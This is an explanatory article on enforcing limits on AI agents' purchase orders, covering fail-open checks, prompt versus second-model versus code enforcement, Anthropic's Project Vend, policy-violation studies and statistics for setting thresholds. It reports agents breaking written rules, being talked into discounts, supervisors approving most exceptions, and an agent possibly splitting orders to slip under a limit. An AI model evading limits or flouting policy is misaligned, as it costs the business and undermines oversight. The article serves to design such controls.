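Programmers also have to decide what happens exactly at the limit. In an AWS example, the written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code allows only refunds below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would not get the money. This error matters because people often choose round numbers for both limits and payments.

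### Missing data, absent approvers and failed checks

The software needs an instruction for products that have no limit yet, such as new ones. If it treats the missing limit as zero, it blocks every order for them. AWS takes this approach with its rules for agents and refuses any action that no rule permits. If the software skips the check instead, it lets through an order for 600 cases of a product that nobody has sold before. Anthropic's software for managing developers' use of its models works this way, so a developer with no cap can spend without limit.

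The choice can also depend on how the comparison is written in code. Many programming languages store a missing number as a special value, and any comparison with it counts as false. If the limit is missing, a rule that blocks an order *if it is above the limit* lets every order through, while a rule that sends an order *only if it is at or below the limit* blocks every order. The two-threshold rule above follows the second pattern. If the quantity is stored as this special value, or both limits are, both comparisons fail and the order goes to the buyer.

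The check may stop working, for example because its database is down. A check "fails open" if recommendations then proceed without it, and "fails closed" if they stop. Anthropic's software waits two seconds for its database and, if no answer comes, lets the request proceed by default, though customers can choose to block it instead. Failing open keeps a database fault from halting everyone's work, but only failing closed prevents unchecked spending. For cybersecurity work, where an agent could damage other people's computers, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out.

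Suppose 1 in 200 of the wholesaler's recommendations is badly wrong and the check is down 1 percent of the time. If the two faults are unrelated, failing open lets one unchecked error through in every 20,000 recommendations. Failing closed stops 1 in 100, almost all of them correct. On these numbers, failing open is better unless a single error would be very expensive. However, the faults may well be related. If the order history and the stock count are in the same database, the model is most likely to make bad recommendations when the check is down.

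The software also needs a default for when an approver doesn't answer. Stripe gives a company's software two seconds to respond to a card payment. If it doesn't respond, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to the company's settings. The wholesaler can wait until the supplier's deadline, when it could order last week's quantity. If the buyer approves Monday's recommendation on Thursday, the stock may have changed, so the software should recompute the order before sending it.

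The company also has to decide how much one approval covers. When a Google Cloud customer lifts a spending cap by hand, the cap doesn't take effect again that month unless the customer raises the amount. If the wholesaler's software worked like this, a buyer who approved a correct order for 80 cases on the 3rd would also turn off the check that could stop a mistaken order for 600 on the 10th. Limiting each approval to one order avoids this.

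### What to tell the model after a rejection

If an agent learns only that its order failed, it may submit the same order again. Anthropic's software gives a blocked developer the cap's reset time and signals the developer's program not to retry.

An error message can also give too much detail. An agent that is told the limit is 70 cases may order exactly 70, which has the same effect as clipping, or split the 600 cases into nine orders of 70 or fewer. It is more useful for the message to point to the likely mistake, for example by reminding the agent that the field counts cases of twelve. After one or two failed corrections, the software should send the order to a person.

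If the company asks the agent to explain a large order, someone has to check the explanation. Staff at Masters asked one pharmacy why it needed so much oxycodone, and the pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes. According to Pillard, Masters had no record that anyone had asked for the homes' names or how many residents they had. An AI agent can produce an equally plausible reason, such as a local festival, and the buyer should look up the festival before releasing the order.

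The agent's software must also detect rejections. When Amazon Business refuses a valid order for a business reason, its system returns the standard web code for a successful request, with a separate rejection code inside the response. A program that reads only the first code would treat the order as placed. It might then count the goods as on their way and not reorder until stock ran out.

### Keeping the original value

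The company should save the model's proposal before any program or person changes it. In a hospital trial of alerts for blood-thinning drugs, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, clinicians changed their original order after 83 of 243 alerts, but the hospital's record system did not store the original versions of those orders. The researchers had to redesign the data collection to capture each order before the clinician made it final.

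If the wholesaler stores only the 70 cases it ordered, nobody can tell later whether the model proposed 71 or 600. A useful record contains the proposed value, the limit at the time, the response, the final value and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also cover changes to the limit. Anthropic's software records who changed each cap and its old and new values, so a company can tell whether an order passed because it was normal or because someone had raised the limit the day before. The wholesaler will also need the original values when it next computes its limits, because otherwise clipped orders would enter the history as real demand.

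## Should the limit be written in the prompt, given to a second AI or enforced in code?

The wholesaler could put its limit of 100 cases in three places. It could write "never order more than 100 cases" in the prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before it starts work. It could give the rule to a second model that reviews each order. Or, as in the examples so far, it could have ordinary software compare the number of cases with the limit before the order reaches the supplier.

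| Place | What it can judge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything the model can read, including the reason for an unusual order | The model misreads the rule or sets it aside |
| Second model | The same, plus what the first model did and why | It makes the same mistake as the first model |
| Code | Only the facts that someone has turned into fields, such as a quantity | It applies a badly written rule as strictly as a good one |

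### An AI shopkeeper with written instructions

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

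The prompt set an upper limit on orders by giving the machine's capacity as about 10 products per slot and the storage space as about 30 of each product, followed by "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". No program could enforce that sentence as it stands because it doesn't define "excessively", so the model had to decide whether an order for 40, for example, was too large.

Claudius handled everyday restocking fairly well, reordering products when they ran low. Then an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Anthropic does not give the number of cubes, so it is unclear whether the purchase broke the instruction. Either way, a quantity limit would not have corrected the selling price.

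The published part of the prompt included an instruction to make a profit but no minimum price or maximum discount. Claudius quoted prices for cubes without looking up what they cost. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero that employees could take for free from the fridge next to the shop.

Customers talked Claudius into many discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when about 99 percent of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That tendency works against a rule in a prompt each time a customer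 asks for an exception.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, better search tools and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. In a message to Claudius, Cash announced that the quarterly revenue target was $15,000, that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin under 50 percent. If the margin is the share of the price that is profit, an item that costs $6 has to sell for at least $12.

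After the manager's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, but Cash was much less strict than the drop in discounts suggests. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than discounts. On the $12 item, a 25 percent discount still leaves a profit of $3, whereas a full refund leaves a loss of $6 if the customer keeps the item.

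Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager. It attributed the manager's poor performance partly to both agents being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots. For example, both were ready to sign a contract that fixed a price for onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

Other changes helped more. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and better prompts reduced unwise discounts. The effect of each change is hard to isolate because Anthropic also upgraded the models and tools, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Wall Street Journal reporters who later tested the shop still found ways to get free goods.

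Anthropic gave Claudius no payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. This safeguard did not depend on either model's judgement, because Claudius had no way to pay even if a customer persuaded it to buy something.

Anthropic could have enforced the margin rule similarly. The inventory system already held each item's cost, so the checkout software could have refused any price below twice that cost. It would also have needed a matching rule for refunds and credits, or customers would have kept getting overly generous deals through those.

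### How software checks an agent's action

AWS sells a check of this kind for AI agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request against the company's rules. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a $450 refund:

1. The agent requests the refund tool and fills in two fields, the order number and the amount.
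2. The gateway builds an authorisation request from these fields, the name of the tool and the user's identity, which it takes from the login data.
3. The software compares the request with every rule. One rule permits refunds if the user is "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500.
4. Both conditions hold, so the refund goes ahead. For a refund of $650, no rule would match, and the software would refuse it.

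The numerical part of such a rule is short. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses `context.input.amount < 1000`. In the tutorial's tests, a $500 refund passes and a $2,000 refund does not. The wholesaler's version could be `context.input.cases <= 100`. A company can also describe the rule in English and let AWS translate it.

The wording of the agent's request doesn't affect the result, because the software compares only the fields. However, the agent fills in some of those fields. This is safe for the amount, since the refund tool pays out the same figure the software checked. But a field that raises the limit, such as "promotion: yes", should come from a source the agent cannot change, as the expected price does in a price check.

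These rules also can't calculate the mean of the last twelve orders or add up this week's, because, according to AWS, each decision depends only on the request and the user's details. The wholesaler would have to calculate its limit in another program and write the result into the rule. The software doesn't support comparisons of dates either, so the wholesaler would have to replace the rule to get a higher limit in December.

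### Payment permissions with a limit inside

A shop or bank that receives a payment from someone else's agent cannot see which rules the agent's owner has set. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, therefore attaches the limits to the payment. The user signs a mandate, a digital permission that other companies can verify. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can contain, including a maximum amount, permitted sellers and a range of dates.

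When the user will not be present for a purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the payment to be checked against the user's limits in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. The user signs an open mandate in advance, for instance for up to $200 at one shop. The agent finds a product and presents a closed mandate for a specific payment, such as $199. The company that supplies the payment details compares the closed mandate with every limit in the open one. If the payment breaks a limit, the agent receives an error instead of the means to pay. The comparison must run in deterministic code even if the company uses a language model for its other communication.

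For repeated purchases, the user can add a budget, and the company that checks the mandate must keep a running total. With a budget of $1,000, five payments of $199 pass and the sixth fails.

The standard defines the maximum in whole cents, so a limit of $200 is written as 20000. But one example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a developer followed that example and entered 200 to mean $200, the software would enforce a limit of $2.

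AP2 is still at an early stage. Version 0.2 introduced payments without the user present and is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on secure login and payments. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) objects that the protocol records what an agent spent but doesn't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve. A $199 purchase of the wrong product still satisfies a $200 limit. A separate mandate for the order's contents can restrict what the agent buys, but only in ways the user thought to specify.

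### How often agents break written rules

Language models have broken ordering rules in simulations, and tests in customer service show that enforcing rules in code can prevent most violations. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, on simulated airline and retail customers. When the company's policy was only in the prompt, 66.3 percent of the airline agent's actions that changed data broke it, as did 30.8 percent of the retail agent's. The airline figure is 36.8 percent under a looser reading of a rule about asking customers for confirmation. With a software check between the agent and its tools, the shares fell to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and 6.9 percent for the retail agent on the strict reading, and the airline agent completed tasks more consistently.

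Rules in the prompt also work much better with some models than with others. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding rules to the prompt reduced the average violation rate in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent, but the rate for individual models ranged from 25 to 85 percent. Some rules depended on facts that the models did not have, so not every violation means that a model ignored a rule.

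A limit can hold even when the agent fails a test. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested six models at a simulated support desk whose software refused refunds above $500. Some models often failed their tasks, for instance because they never found the right tool, but no refund above the limit went through. The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and they tested a simulated copy of it, so the result is stronger evidence for the design than for the product.

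*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises companies to use code wherever they can define a rule precisely. Defining rules precisely is difficult. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate written policies into rules for software, and 37 percent of the airline rules it proposed had structural defects. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before any other action, which blocked the lookup it needed to identify them. Another required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

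The researchers' program found such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. To find rules that worked but were too strict, the researchers instead replayed recorded conversations and counted the refusals. In an earlier test project, one rule would have refused 95.9 percent of an agent's calls in conversations that had ended well. The wholesaler could similarly replay its past orders before enforcing a new rule.

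### What a number can't show

Many rules depend on what happened before the agent acted. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examined an airline's policy and found that 29 of its 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier lookups. A booking request looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to it, so a check based only on the request will either allow bookings the customer hasn't agreed to or block ones they have.

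They also give a formula for the error caused by this missing context. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is correct, given everything that happened before it. If a check has to estimate *p* from the proposal alone, its average squared error increases by at least the variance of *p* among identical proposals. Suppose half of the wholesaler's recommendations for 80 cases come before a confirmed promotion and are correct (*p* = 1), and half come from a faulty stock count and are wrong (*p* = 0). The best estimate for any recommendation of 80 cases is then 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25. Giving the check the promotion calendar can reduce this error to zero, which even a cleverer program can't do without the calendar.

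Kang and colleagues used 50 airline tasks to compare a code check that could not see the conversation with a check by a second model that could. The second model was always the same model as the agent it reviewed. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No check | Code without the conversation | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
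| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 30 |

The code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Claude already consistently refused nearly all improper requests, so it had little to gain from a stricter check. The software in the study by Yu and colleagues did better partly because it kept track of facts from earlier lookups and customers' replies, and partly because the agent it checked broke far more rules to begin with.

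The second model's advantage came from reading the conversation. When a simpler version of the reviewer couldn't see the dialogue, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change failed. Asking GPT 5.4 to check its own actions raised its score only from 23 to 25. The second model helped much less outside the airline tests, adding one successful task out of 114 in both retail and telecoms.

Seymour Cash was also the same model as the agent it supervised, yet it approved most exceptions. Several differences may explain this. Kang and colleagues' reviewer judged one action at a time against a written checklist and was told to trust only facts confirmed by lookups. Cash discussed business strategy with Claudius, sometimes all night, and pursued sales targets. The airline tests also used newer models. Even so, when the researchers planted false claims in the conversations or data, the number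 of improper requests the reviewer refused in every attempt fell from all 24 to between 21 and 23. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes another model that checks agents against company policy, warns against using that model as the only control on high-stakes actions.

Some rules are hard to express in code. Ordinary software would struggle to recognise an unsupported claim, for example, but a language model can try. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) built an agent that explains the performance of a bank's sales staff to managers. Its prompt forbade recommendations about promotion or pay, as well as claims that the data didn't support. With these and other detailed instructions, the average number of violations fell from 2.1 to 0.1 per answer. This is weak evidence, since the researchers wrote the 20 test questions themselves and only one person counted the violations.

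### Using all three

The wholesaler can best prevent confusion between cases and units in the prompt. There it can explain that the order field counts cases of twelve and that most orders are between 40 and 70 cases, and it can tell the agent to look up promotions before ordering more. If the agent follows these instructions, the later checks will have fewer errors to catch.

A second model could then review orders between 70 and 140 cases, the middle band of the two-threshold rule. It would need access to the promotion calendar and the stock records, because a reviewer that sees only the agent's summary will repeat any error in it. It should also have a checklist and no sales target. Reviews add time, which is another reason to limit them to unusual orders. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the reviewer from *PolicyGuard*, simulated conversations took 74 percent longer on average, while their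 own software took microseconds per decision.

Code would hold every order above 140 cases until a person approved it, and neither model could change that number. If the wholesaler needs 50 cases and the reviewer wrongly approves 130, the wholesaler has 80 cases too many, which is expensive but far less so than the 550 extra from the mistaken order for 600. Code should also track the weekly total.

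The evidence for this combination comes from tests of its parts. Yu and colleagues added code to an agent that already had the policy in its prompt, and Kang and colleagues added a second model to one. Project Vend combined prompts, a second model and a person who had to be involved in purchases, but Anthropic did not test what each contributed. Kang and colleagues suggest adding fixed software rules and human review to their second model, but did not measure how much that would help.

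## How is the size of the limit chosen?

The wholesaler's two-threshold rule uses limits of 70 and 140 cases. Both limits are easy to compute, but the wholesaler can't determine from them how many correct orders the rule will stop. For some rules, a company can calculate that number in advance and compare the cost of stopping correct orders with the cost of the errors that a higher limit would let through.

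### How often a past maximum stops a correct order

Suppose the wholesaler blocks every order above the largest of its last twelve weekly orders. If next week is no different in kind from those twelve, each of the thirteen correct orders is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of blocking next week's is 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent. In general, the next value exceeds the maximum of n past values with probability 1 ÷ (n + 1). A company with 1,000 such products would block about 77 correct orders a week. At five minutes each, a buyer would spend more than six hours reviewing them.

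The same reasoning works for longer periods. Suppose the limit stays the same for the next m weeks. At least one correct order will exceed it if the largest of all n + m orders is among the new ones, and the probability of that is m ÷ (n + m). For the wholesaler, this is 25 percent over four weeks, 50 percent over twelve and 81 percent over a year.

EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009), a US government handbook on groundwater monitoring, uses these formulas to detect leaks from waste sites. An operator takes the highest background measurement as the limit and compares new measurements from a well with it. The operator needs at least 38 background measurements to be 95 percent sure that two new ones from clean water will both stay within the limit. RDocumentation's *predIntNpar*, a help page for a statistics program, works through a case from the handbook with 18 background measurements and four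 new ones. One new value, 14, exceeds the background maximum of 12, but this would happen 18 percent of the time in clean water, so it is weak evidence of a leak.

The false-stop rate falls slowly as the order history grows. A rate of 1 percent requires 99 past orders, or almost two years of weekly data. Lowering it to 0.1 percent requires 999 orders, or about 19 years, and few products sell at the same level for that long.

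The number of false stops also depends on whether the reference window moves. If the wholesaler always uses the last twelve orders, it can expect 52 ÷ 13 = 4 false stops per product in a year. If it keeps every order since the start, the chance of a false stop falls from 1/13 in the first week to 1/64 in the last week of the year, and the expected number is about 1.6. Both figures assume that correct orders enter the history even when the rule has stopped them.

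The calculation assumes that the orders are exchangeable, meaning that the thirteen weekly amounts were equally likely to occur in any sequence. Growing sales break this assumption because they make the latest order the most likely to be the largest, and seasonal changes in sales break it too. The calculation also assumes that the AI system's correct recommendations resemble the past orders, which they won't if the system orders less often than the buyer did. Ties slightly lower the chance of exceeding the limit, since an order for exactly 70 cases doesn't exceed a limit of 70.

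Even when the assumptions hold, 7.7 percent is an average over many products. Some products will have had twelve quiet weeks, so their maximum will be too low. Assuming independent orders and fixed limits, a product's limit stops more than 20 percent of its correct orders only if all twelve past orders were below the 80th percentile of demand, which has a probability of 0.8¹², or 6.9 percent. About 69 of the 1,000 products would have this problem, and their buyers would probably think the check was broken.

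EPA also suggests using the second-largest past value as the limit when the largest looks like an error but nobody can prove it. For the wholesaler, that limit would be 60 cases, and the false-stop rate would double to 2 in 13. Another EPA suggestion, taking a second sample before concluding that a well is leaking, would help the wholesaler less. A freak reading usually doesn't recur in a second water sample, but if demand has really risen, a recomputed order for 80 cases will still be about 80.

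### Limits based on the average

The false-stop rate for a limit of twice the average has no exact formula like 1 ÷ (n + 1), because it depends on how the orders vary. Markov's inequality gives one upper bound. If a quantity is never negative, at most 1 ÷ k of its values can be at or above k times the mean, so at most half of all orders can be at least twice the mean. If more than half were, those orders alone would add up to more than the total of all orders, which is impossible.

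A limit of twice the mean gives a bound of 50 percent, which is too weak to be very useful. To guarantee a false-stop rate of at most 1 percent this way, the wholesaler would need a limit of 100 times the mean, or 5,000 cases.

Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation. Under this inequality, at most 1 ÷ (1 + k²) of values are k or more standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this bound with the share under a normal distribution.

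| Limit | Largest possible share of orders at or above it | Share if orders follow a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 20% | 2.3% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 10% | 0.13% |
| Mean + 5 standard deviations | 3.8% | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Mean + 10 standard deviations | 1.0% | practically zero |

The bounds describe the worst case, but some ordinary products come close to it. Suppose a company orders 100 cases of a product every tenth week and nothing in between. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so an order for 100 is ten times the mean and exactly three standard deviations above it. Such an order occurs in 10 percent of weeks, which both inequalities allow. A company that assumed a normal distribution would expect one about once in 14 years.

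Both inequalities and the normal percentages use the true mean and standard deviation, but twelve orders give only rough estimates of these. EPA allows for this with a slightly different formula: limit = mean + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n). Here n is the number of past values, and t comes from a standard table and is larger when n is smaller. With twelve values and a target of 1 percent, t is 2.718 and the wholesaler's limit is about 74 cases. Solving the formula for t shows that a limit three standard deviations above the mean of twelve orders has a false-stop rate of about 0.7 percent, five times the textbook figure, even if demand is exactly normal.

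The same method gives a limit of 73 cases for a 5 percent chance of any false stop in the next four weeks. The past-maximum rule sets a limit only three cases lower, but its chance of a false stop in those weeks is 25 percent. Most of this apparent improvement comes from assuming a normal distribution. The wholesaler's orders would pass the normality check that EPA uses in its example, with a score of 0.90 against a minimum of 0.859. However, twelve orders give very little evidence of how often an order for 90 cases might occur.

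### Choosing the false-stop rate first

A company can also start from the false-stop rate it wants and work back to the limit. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a score that is higher for more unusual values. It can be the order quantity itself or the output of a complicated model.
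2. Compute the score for n past values known to be normal. If the score comes from a model, these must be different values from the ones used to train it.
3. Compute the score for the new value and count how many of the past scores are at least as high.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by n + 1. The result is called a p-value.
5. Flag the new value if its p-value is no higher than the target rate.

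If the past and new values are exchangeable, the chance of flagging a normal value is at most the target rate. This is because, as with the past maximum, a normal new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee therefore holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score catches few errors. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding anomalies in tables of data, adds the procedure as a separate step after the system has produced its scores.

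With only twelve past orders, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 13, or 7.7 percent. An order for 80 cases has this p-value because it is higher than all twelve, and so does an order for 600. If the wholesaler sets a target of 5 percent, the check will never stop an order, however large. With a target of 7.7 percent, the check is identical to the past-maximum rule.

The wholesaler could get more past values by pooling its products. For example, it could divide each order by that product's average in an earlier period and use the ratio as the score. A thousand products with twelve orders each would give 12,000 scores, enough for a target of 0.01 percent. But the guarantee would then apply to the products as a group, so a product with erratic sales would have more than its share of false stops and one with steady sales would have almost none. Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe ways to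 reuse the same data for training and ranking, which help when data are scarce but have different and sometimes weaker guarantees.

Extreme value methods go further and estimate how often orders larger than any in the record will occur. Engineers use the same theory to decide how high to build dikes. The most common version looks only at values above some high level and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. In the simplest case, where the frequency of large orders falls off exponentially, the formula is:

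limit = u + b × ln(s ÷ q)

Here u is the high level, b is the average amount by which orders above u exceed it, s is the share of orders above u, and q is the target false-stop rate. Suppose the wholesaler pools 500 orders for similar products. Of these, 25 (5 percent) exceed 70 cases, by an average of 8. For a target of 0.1 percent, the limit is 70 + 8 × ln(50), or about 101 cases. Conformal prediction could not reach that target with 500 orders, because its smallest possible p-value would be 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2 percent.

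Setting a limit beyond the range of the data assumes that the curve continues in the same way there. Most versions include a shape parameter, which is zero for an exponential tail and higher if very large orders are more common. Raising it from zero to 0.3, with the average excess still 8, increases the limit from 101 to 112 cases for a target of 0.1 percent, and from 120 to 172 for a target of 0.01 percent. Twenty-five large orders are too few to distinguish reliably between these two shapes, so the limit for the stricter target is mostly guesswork. The method also assumes that large orders occur independently and for the same reasons as before. If the company has never run a national promotion, a curve fitted to its past orders cannot predict how large the orders for the first one will be.

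### What a stop costs and what an error costs

These methods can achieve a target, but the company has to decide what the target should be. That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a false stop costs the wholesaler $50 in a buyer's time and a late delivery, while a wrong order that goes through costs $5,000. Let p be the probability that a particular recommendation is wrong. Letting it through costs p × $5,000 on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × $50. Stopping is cheaper if

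p > C_stop ÷ (C_stop + C_error)

where C_stop is the cost of a false stop and C_error the cost of a missed error. For the wholesaler, the threshold is 50 ÷ 5,050, or about 1 percent. It should stop a recommendation that is 98 percent likely to be correct.

This result is standard in machine learning. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general formula for choosing between two options when each kind of mistake has a known penalty. The idea of accepting a penalty to avoid a decision is older and comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a later version of Chow's rule for two possible answers. If a wrong answer has a penalty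 of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of 0.2, the machine should answer only when one of the two answers has a probability above 80 percent.

In Chow's model, a rejection costs the same whether or not the answer would have been correct. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states that the model should reject when the expected loss from answering is higher than the cost of rejecting. This rule suits the wholesaler if the buyer spends $50 worth of time on every held order, whether or not the order is wrong. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1 percent, instead of the 0.99 percent that applies when only false stops cost money. The gap widens as stops become more expensive. At $2,000 per stop, the threshold is 40 percent if the wholesaler pays for every stop and 29 percent if it pays only for false ones.

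Both formulas also assume that stopping a wrong order prevents the error. If the buyer catches only half of the wrong orders that the rule stops, stopping a wrong order saves $2,500 on average instead of $5,000, and the threshold in Chow's version doubles to 2 percent.

The cost of an error usually rises with the size of the transaction. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8 percent. This is a reason for the wholesaler to check expensive products more strictly, even if errors are no more common there.

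Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. Elkan's example is a well-known set of German loan data, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to the other two outcomes. A bank with one customer for each of the four outcomes earns 1 from the good customer it lends to, loses 5 on the bad one and gains nothing from the two it refuses, so it ends up 4 worse off. If it lends to four good customers instead, it ends up 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the listed costs differ by only 6 because they count the profit lost by refusing a good customer and leave out the profit earned by accepting one. The wholesaler could avoid this mistake by comparing how much money it would have after each outcome.

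The hardest number to obtain is p, because an order doesn't come with a stated probability of being wrong. One way to estimate it is to group past recommendations by size and count how many in each group were wrong. Suppose 3 of 400 recommendations between 1.4 and 2 times the average were wrong (0.75 percent), as were 2 of 20 above twice the average (10 percent). With a threshold of 1 percent, the limit would be twice the average. These counts are small, though, and two more errors in the first group would have put it above the threshold as well.

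The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the probabilities are estimates. It recommends choosing the threshold from measured rates of correct and false alarms. For the wholesaler, that means trying several limits on the same recommendations and adding up what each would have cost.

### Why most stops can be false

Suppose the company's AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 0.5 percent are wrong. The limit blocks 80 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the correct ones.

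| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 239 stops, about one in six, are justified. There are so many more correct recommendations than wrong ones that even 2 percent of the correct ones outnumber all the errors. Overlooking this and judging the rule accurate from its percentages alone is the base-rate fallacy.

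Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works through the same problem for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. A small network might produce a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other entries, about a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 98 percent are false. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70 to 100 percent increases the share of correct alarms only from 58 to 66 percent.

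The company's figures show a similar pattern. If the limit caught all 50 errors, the share of stops that are justified would rise from 17 to 20 percent. If it instead stopped only 0.5 percent of correct recommendations, the share would be about 44 percent. Axelsson suggests that even 50 percent false alarms would be too many for most human operators, citing research on power stations and other industrial plants. There had been no such experiments on network security.

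A rule with mostly false stops can still be worth having. The 199 false stops cost $9,950 at $50 each, while the 40 errors caught would have cost $200,000. The rule would lose money only if an error cost less than about five times as much as a false stop. This assumes that the buyer keeps reading the alerts carefully, which becomes less likely as the share of false ones grows.

To choose between limits, the company can compare total costs. The figures below are invented, except that the second row repeats the example above.

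| Limit | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct recommendations stopped | Total cost if an error costs $5,000 | Total cost if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × average | 30 | 20 | $101,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 × average | 40 | 199 | $59,950 | $14,950 |
| 1.5 × average | 45 | 600 | $55,000 | $32,500 |
| 1.25 × average | 46 | 1,500 | $95,000 | $77,000 |

If an error costs $5,000, the cheapest of the four limits is 1.5 times the average. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average adds 406 stops, of which 5 catch an error. That is 1.2 percent, just above the cost rule's threshold of 1 percent. The next reduction adds 901 stops but catches only one more error, so it costs more than it saves. If an error costs only $500, the cheapest limit is three times the average. It is twice as high only because an error costs less, since the AI system, the orders and the error rate are the same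 in both cases.

Some companies may prefer to directly control the share of flags that are false alarms, for instance because their buyers will ignore a check that is usually wrong. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain how to do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The company chooses an acceptable share, α, and sorts the week's p-values for its m recommendations from lowest to highest. It compares the first with α ÷ m, the second with 2α ÷ m and so on, then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and flags that recommendation and every one before it. In a test on US space shuttle data, with α set to 20 percent and 1,000 normal values for comparison, 18 percent of the flagged values were false alarms and the software found 99 percent of the anomalies.

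The company would need many past scores to match this. With 1,000 recommendations a week, 5 of them wrong, and α at 20 percent, flagging exactly those 5 requires each to have a p-value of at most 5 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 percent, which takes at least 999 past scores. The procedure also needs the whole week's recommendations at once. Other versions handle recommendations that arrive one at a time, but they are more cautious and so miss more errors.

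### Testing a limit before it takes effect

The company needs real figures to replace the invented ones, and it can collect most of them before the limit stops a single order.

A company can test a limit by replaying past orders. For each past week, it computes the limit from the data available at that time and checks whether that limit would have stopped the order. Using later data makes a limit look too lenient, as with the wholesaler's order for 70 cases. If the wholesaler starts with the first six orders and moves forward week by week, the past-maximum rule stops one order in six.

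Splunk sells a version of this test for people who monitor computer systems. According to Splunk, its software proposes alert thresholds based on past data and shows where the current and proposed thresholds would each have raised alerts. Splunk advises users to reject a proposal that would have raised many alerts while the system was working normally.

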